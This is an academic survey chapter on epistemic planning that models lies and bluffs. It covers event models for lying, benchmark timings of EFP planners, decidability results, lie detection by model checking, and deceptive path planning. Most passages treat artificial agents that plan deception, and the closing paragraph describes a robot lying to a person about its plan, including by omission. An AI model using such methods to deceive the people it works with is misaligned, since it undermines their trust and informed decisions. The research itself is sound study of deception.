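| Depth of nested beliefs | EFP, plan of 3 actions | RP-MEP, plan of 3 actions | EFP, plan of 4 actions | RP-MEP, plan of 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.58 | 9.33 | 409.53 | 9.41 |
| 4 | 21.58 | 3,189.05 | 409.53 | 3,201.13 |
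| 5 or more | 21.58 | no result in time | 409.53 | no result in time |

The planners slow down for different reasons. RP-MEP needs a separate fact for every chain of beliefs. Four agents give 4 chains of the form "i believes", 16 of the form "i believes that j believes" and 256 at depth four, even before counting negations. The length of the plan hardly matters. EFP stores possibilities, which settle beliefs of every depth at once, so depth makes no difference. But a single extra action made its search 19 times as long. (The thesis gives the time limit as 1,800 seconds, which does not agree with the two results above 3,000.)

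Which planner is better therefore depends on the problem. The lie about the rigged coin involves what l believes about c's belief, which is a depth of two, and RP-MEP was faster at that depth. Fabiano acknowledges that RP-MEP outperforms EFP whenever the depth is reasonable. EFP is better when the goal involves longer chains of belief or common belief, and when writing out the effects by hand would take a lot of work.

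The switch to possibilities made EFP much faster. On a coin-in-the-box problem that needs seven actions, the search took 317 seconds with Kripke models, 38 seconds when the program also reduced each model to its smallest equivalent, and 7 seconds with possibilities. According to Fabiano, adding attitudes barely slows EFP on problems it can solve with or without them. But he wrote in 2021 that epistemic planners still struggled with toy examples, and that this was probably one reason the field lacked convincing practical applications.

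The Grapevine test is weak evidence about planning with lies, because it makes little use of the new attitudes and the thesis reports the plans' lengths but not their contents. Pham, Son and Pontelli write in *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements* that no earlier system could generate a plan containing a lie, although Son and Pontelli also co-wrote the 2021 paper. EFP can calculate the effects of a lie, since it drew the diagrams for the rigged-coin examples, but finding a plan that requires a lie is harder.

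## Planning with lies and misleading announcements (from 2022)

A program can find a plan that contains a lie only if lies are among the actions it can try. In *Update Models for Lying and Misleading Announcements*, Pham, Son and Pontelli (2022) added lies to mA*, together with bluffs, which they call misleading announcements. They expect such plans to be useful in strategy games, military operations and negotiation, and point out that even cooperative agents may need to tell a white lie.

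Their event models rest on two assumptions about agents who hear a statement:

1. An agent who is already certain whether the statement is true, rightly or wrongly, keeps that belief. So does an agent who realises that the speaker is being untruthful.
2. An agent who is uncertain, and cannot tell that the speaker is being untruthful, believes the statement.

Son calls the first kind of agent "opinionated" and the second eager to get rid of uncertainty. These agents are in effect Steiner's sceptical listeners with an added check on the speaker's sincerity.

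A statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false, even if it is true, so Sartre's prisoner is a liar under this definition. When several agents make a statement together, it is a lie if all of them believe it is false, and misleading if none of them has an opinion on whether it is true. If one of two agents believes it is false and the other has no opinion, their joint statement fits neither definition.

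### The six events of a lie

Suppose the coin lies tails up, a has looked, and a says "heads". The event model contains these events:

| Event | Precondition | Whose view it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Lie (actual) | a believes tails | a, and full observers who see through the lie |
| False statement | tails | full observers who believe tails |
| True statement | heads | full observers who do not believe tails |
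| Unheard, tails | tails | partial observers |
| Unheard, heads | heads | partial observers |
| Nothing | none | oblivious agents |

The model is edge-conditioned, so an agent's arrows between events depend on what the agent believes beforehand. If b is a full observer, b's arrows from the actual event lead to:

- the lie, if b believes that a believes tails;
- the false statement, if b believes tails, or believes that a does;
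- the true statement, if b does not believe tails.

More than one of these conditions can hold at once. They produce different results for three listeners:

| Listener b | Beliefs before | Events b considers possible | Belief about the coin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | undecided about the coin, but sure that a has looked | true statement | heads |
| Certain | tails, but unsure whether a has looked | false statement | tails |
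| Suspicious | undecided about the coin, but sure that a believes tails | lie, false statement, true statement | undecided |

The uncertain listener is b from the original coin story, who has arrows to both t and h. The true statement can happen only at h, so after the update b's only arrow leads to a world where the coin is heads up and a believes it is. The certain listener has seen the coin in secret. The false statement can happen at every world this listener considers possible, so the update removes none of them.

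Suppose the suspicious listener, b, has overheard agent a mutter "tails" but thinks that a may have misread the coin. Agent b then considers two worlds possible, one with the coin tails up and one with it heads up, and a believes tails in both. The lie can therefore happen in both worlds, and b stays undecided.

Such listeners must be rare. If b trusted a's competence, b would have believed tails as soon as b learnt that a believed tails. Somebody who only thinks that a might be lying is not suspicious in this sense. The uncertain listener considers it possible that a has seen tails, but still believes a's "heads".

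If c sees the conversation but is too far away to hear it, c considers both unheard events possible. In each, an undecided b learns which side of the coin is up. So c stays undecided about the coin but believes that b now knows, and does not suspect that a has deceived b.

One property Son lists for the update is that the full observers who believed tails before the lie commonly believe tails after it. This needs a further assumption. If b and c have each secretly looked into the box, each will think that the lie has fooled the other, so they both believe tails but do not commonly believe it. The event model handles this case correctly, and only the stated property is too strong.

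### What changes for a bluff

A misleading announcement has the same six events, with these differences:

- The precondition of the actual event is that a believes neither heads nor tails.
- A listener sees through the bluff by believing that a has no opinion, rather than that a believes the opposite.
- A partial observer can also recognise the bluff, because an agent who knows that a has no opinion needn't hear what a says.
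- Anyone who accepts the statement also comes to believe that a believes it.

Using separate models for lies and bluffs causes a problem, because which model applies depends on what the speaker really believes, and the listener cannot see that. Suppose b is undecided and is certain that a has not looked into the box. If b is right, a's "heads" is a bluff, and b sees through it. But if a has secretly looked and seen tails, "heads" is a lie. Under the model for lies, b rejects the announcement only if b believes that a believes tails. Agent b does not, and so believes heads. Agent b therefore reacts differently in the two cases, despite having the same beliefs and hearing the same word. Believing the lie also conflicts with b's certainty that a had not looked.

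Bluffing causes a different problem, a violation of axiom 5. After agent *a* says "heads" without looking, *a* is still undecided about the coin, but the arrows for *a* lead to a world where *a* believes heads. Agent *a* is therefore no longer certain of being undecided.

### Trust by default

These models do not record who trusts whom. An undecided listener believes any speaker it cannot catch being untruthful, and if b has caught a once, this does not affect how b takes a's next statement. Pham and colleagues mention that a listener's attitude could depend on the speaker and the topic, but leave this outside their scope. Their models handle the speaker's sincerity better than *Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* did the year before, because listeners can reason about what the speaker believes, but they have no equivalent of the attitudes in that paper.

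Son illustrates lying with the example of telling everyone that he is a billionaire: they laugh, and nobody believes him. In the model, the only people who disbelieve him are those who already believe that he is not a billionaire, or that he does not think he is one. A stranger who knows nothing about his finances would believe him. In his 2024 talk, Son acknowledged that an undecided listener's reaction might depend on their attitude to the speaker.

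The lying models also take the sets of full, partial and oblivious observers from the actual world, whereas the newer models for other actions determine these sets separately at each world. So if b listens at the keyhole while a lies to c, a is aware of b in the model. Son notes that the results on lying may therefore need revisiting.

### A five-step plan with a lie

In 2023, Pham and colleagues built the six-event models into a planner, EFP3.0, which reuses much of the code of the first EFP. Their example is a variation on the story of the locked box, in which b and c are not looking at the box. Agent a wants to find out which face is showing and to make both b and c believe the opposite. With the coin tails up, the plan is:

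1. a signals b to look at the box.
2. a signals c to look at the box.
3. a opens the box.
4. a peeks inside and sees tails.
5. a announces "heads".

The first two steps provide the audience, because only agents who are looking will hear the announcement. Agent a has to peek to know which face to lie about. With the steps in this order, b and c also see agent a peek, so they have good reason to think that it knows the answer.

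The event model does not require them to have that reason. Agent a could open the box and peek, then signal b and c and lie. Since b and c did not notice the peek, they would still be certain that a did not know how the coin lay. A person in their place would ask how a knew, but b and c would believe a, because the model for lies does not test whether they think a knows.

EFP3.0 starts from all the Kripke models that fit the description of the initial situation. It keeps a queue of partial plans, and at each step it takes the first one and checks whether the goal is true in every resulting model. If not, it extends the plan with each action that the agents can perform in all of those models, calculates the new models, and adds the longer plans to the queue.

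One version searches breadth-first, trying all shorter plans before any longer one, so the first plan it finds is as short as possible. The other uses a heuristic that favours plans satisfying more parts of the goal. In the coin example the goal has three parts: a knows which side of the coin is up, b is wrong about it, and c is wrong about it. Signalling and opening the box satisfy none of these, so the heuristic gives no guidance until a peeks.

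### How long the search takes

Pham and colleagues compared EFP3.0 with EFP1.0 and EFP2.0 on a 2.9 GHz quad-core Intel Core i5 computer with 16 GB of memory. Each search had an hour. They took four standard test domains and made new versions whose goals require lies:

- **Coin in the Box**, as above.
- **Grapevine**, where the new version requires some agents to end up with false beliefs about the secrets.
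- **Selective Communication**, in which agents move along a corridor of rooms, and everyone in the speaker's room or a neighbouring one hears what the speaker says.
- **Collaboration and Communication**, in which agents look for boxes in the rooms along a corridor and tell one another where they are.

The table gives a selection of their run times in seconds. The column for EFP2.0 is for its faster version, which uses possibilities.

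| Problem | Shortest plan | EFP2.0 | EFP3.0, breadth-first | EFP3.0 with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, no lies | 7 steps | 3.68 | 144.55 | 2.23 |
| Grapevine, 3 agents, no lies | 4 steps | 3.83 | 136.37 | 0.49 |
| Grapevine, 3 agents, no lies | 5 steps | 23.64 | 1,288.05 | 0.80 |
| Coin, lies | 5 steps | timeout | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Coin, lies | 6 steps | timeout | 35.73 | 1.34 |
| Grapevine, 3 agents, lies | 3 steps | timeout | 77.11 | 1.76 |
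| Grapevine, 3 agents, lies | 4 steps | timeout | 2,012.80 | 3.41 |
| Selective Communication, 7 agents, lies | 8 steps | timeout | 46.60 | timeout |
| Selective Communication, 9 agents, lies | 10 steps | timeout | 902.84 | 3.54 (13 steps) |
| Collaboration, 2 agents, 3 rooms, lies | 7 steps | timeout | 1,349.77 | timeout |

EFP2.0's timeouts on the problems with lies don't measure its speed. The older planners that Pham and colleagues tested use languages that cannot express lies, so they could not have solved these problems in any amount of time. The problems without lies are a fairer comparison, and breadth-first EFP3.0 is often much slower on them. It took 54 times as long as EFP2.0 on the five-step Grapevine problem. But EFP1.0 returned wrong plans for two of the coin problems without lies, and EFP3.0 did not.

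Lies slow the search mainly by adding actions. Grapevine with three agents has 24 possible actions without lies and 42 with them, so the number of four-action sequences rises from 24⁴, or about 330,000, to 42⁴, or about 3.1 million. This ninefold increase accounts for much of the rise in search time from 136 seconds to 2,013, and the larger event models for lies probably account for some of the rest.

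With the heuristic, the four-step Grapevine problem takes 3.41 seconds, about 590 times faster. But the heuristic is unreliable. Of the 31 problems Pham and colleagues report in the versions of the four domains that call for lies, the heuristic search found no plan within the hour for nine and gave a longer plan than necessary for another four. It also failed on two coin problems whose goals involve false beliefs about other agents' beliefs, although these need only three and four steps and the breadth-first search solved them in 0.71 and 7.03 seconds.

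Pham and colleagues attribute the failures to the heuristic being inadmissible, which means it can misjudge the distance to the goal. That explains the longer plans, but not the cases where the search finds no plan. A likelier cause of those cases is that the search can get stuck extending a plan with harmless actions when the plan satisfies most of the goal but cannot achieve the rest. The published algorithm does not check whether it has reached the same situation before.

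The breadth-first version solved all 31 problems, but only because Pham and colleagues stopped increasing the plan length once it timed out. With four agents in Grapevine, it took 178 seconds to find a two-step plan with a lie and could not find a three-step one within an hour. They conclude that epistemic planners are still in their infancy, and Son later called this one a preliminary implementation.

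### Whether EFP3.0 was the first

Pham and colleagues claim to be first because, they say, the languages of existing planners did not cover lying. This was wrong by 2023, because the 2021 extension of EFP already covered trust relations and lies. Their 2023 paper does not cite that work, and its experiments use the 2020 version of EFP2.0, which did not cover lies.

The 2021 supplement starts from a given lie, whereas the 2023 paper gives a goal and a plan that needs a lie to reach it, and measures how long the search takes on dozens of similar problems. In principle, the 2021 planner could also have found such plans, since it already searched through sequences of actions and could calculate a lie's effects. EFP3.0 is the first of these planners in which a listener can recognize a lie by reasoning about what the speaker believes.

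Schwarzentruber (2017) had already described how to reduce the production of lies to epistemic planning in *Intelligent artificial agents that detect and produce lies*. The available actions are whatever the liar can do or say. The plan must achieve the liar's goal and keep everyone's beliefs consistent, so that nobody detects the lie.

### Problems that no program can always solve

The question whether any plan reaches a given goal is called the plan existence problem. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that it is undecidable for epistemic planning in general: no program can answer it correctly in every case. Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make it decidable. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) and Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, report these results:

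| Preconditions of events | Can actions change facts? | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | no | decidable (PSPACE-complete) |
| Plain facts | yes, depending on plain facts | decidable |
| Beliefs about facts | yes, depending on plain facts | undecidable |
| Beliefs about facts | no | undecidable |
| Beliefs about beliefs | no | undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are solvable with a moderate amount of memory, but probably not in a moderate amount of time.

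Achilleos settled the fourth row in April 2026 with a proof that uses a puzzle called Post's Correspondence Problem. The puzzle starts with several kinds of domino, each with one string of zeros and ones on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to determine whether some row of these dominoes, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top as along the bottom. No program can do this for every set of dominoes.

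Achilleos turns each set of dominoes into a planning problem. The Kripke model contains two paths of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom. The plan has two stages:

1. Each action lays one domino by adding its symbols to the ends of the two paths.
2. Each action removes the last symbol from both paths, provided that the two symbols match.

The goal is to remove everything. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always decide whether a plan exists could also decide whether the puzzle is solvable. The result holds for two or more agents, whichever of the usual axioms their beliefs satisfy.

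The precondition of a lie is that the speaker believes the statement is false, so even a lie about a plain fact falls outside the decidable rows of the table. Planning with lies about a coin may still be decidable, since the domino construction needs much stranger event models than a conversation does, but there is no general guarantee. Given enough time and memory, a breadth-first search will find a plan if there is one. If there isn't, the search may run forever, so a user whose search times out can't tell whether a plan exists.

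*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) regains decidability by changing the logic of the agents' beliefs rather than restricting the actions. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) limits how deeply the planning agent can reason about beliefs about beliefs. As Burigana (2025) explains in *Epistemic Planning*, the planner keeps only as much of each Kripke model as it needs to evaluate formulas up to a certain depth. Each action can use up some of that depth, and if the search fails, the planner starts again with a larger limit. If every action has preconditions of depth one, for example, a limit of six is enough to find any five-step plan for making b believe heads.

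In Burigana's comparison on six test domains, this planner timed out on 31 problems and EFP2.0 on 125. The limit suits most lies, because a liar rarely needs to consider more than what the listener believes about the liar's beliefs.

### Detecting lies by model checking

Schwarzentruber also considers how a listener can detect lies. Suppose agents never rule out the actual world unless somebody has lied to them. Then b has detected a lie if b's beliefs become inconsistent after a series of announcements. A program can check for this using model checking, calculating whether a formula is true in a given model. It starts with the initial Kripke model, applies the announcements in order, and checks whether b believes a contradiction.

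This is much easier than planning a lie, because the program already has the sequence of actions and needn't search for it. Schwarzentruber gives the difficulty of both tasks:

| Actions | Checking a given sequence | Finding a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Event models in general | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

In the first row, checking takes a moderate amount of time, while finding a plan probably does not in the worst case.

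The collapse of b's beliefs is the main defect of believed announcements, but it thus also serves as a sign of lying, as it did in Mousavi and Varshosaz's version of the coin game. It does not identify the liar, however. If a says "heads" and c says "tails", an undecided b learns only that one of them said something false. The collapse can also happen when nobody has lied, either because of an honest mistake or because somebody turned the coin over without b noticing and a true announcement of heads followed.

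The test also works only with credulous listeners. The listeners in EFP3.0 reject what contradicts their beliefs, so a lie does not make their beliefs inconsistent and the test never detects it. To detect lies to such listeners, a program would have to check before the announcement whether b believes that the speaker believes the opposite of what is announced.

### Deception in other planners

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to make epistemic planners faster. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025), for instance, uses a neural network to guide the search, and its actions are the three kinds in mA*, which are changing the world, sensing and announcing. No later epistemic planner appears to extend EFP3.0's treatment of lies or combine it with the attitudes of 2021. Burigana has announced a common input language that can express event models in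 full. Modellers could use such a language to describe lies directly, including those van Ditmarsch models, without needing a planner that has a special kind of action for them.

Other planners generate deceptive behaviour without modelling nested beliefs. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), an agent takes a route to its real goal that suggests other goals to an observer. It plans a short stretch at a time, weighing progress against deception, and can change the weights as it moves. The agent makes no announcements, so the question of whether to trust a speaker does not arise.

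*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes how a robot could lie when it explains its plan. The plan may seem strange to a person who has a mistaken idea of what the robot can do. An honest robot explains the plan by searching for true corrections to that idea. It can lie by running the same search without requiring the changes to be true. This gives it many more changes to consider, so lying may take more computation than telling the truth. One way to narrow the search is to allow only lies by omission, which remove something from the person's idea of the robot and add nothing false.
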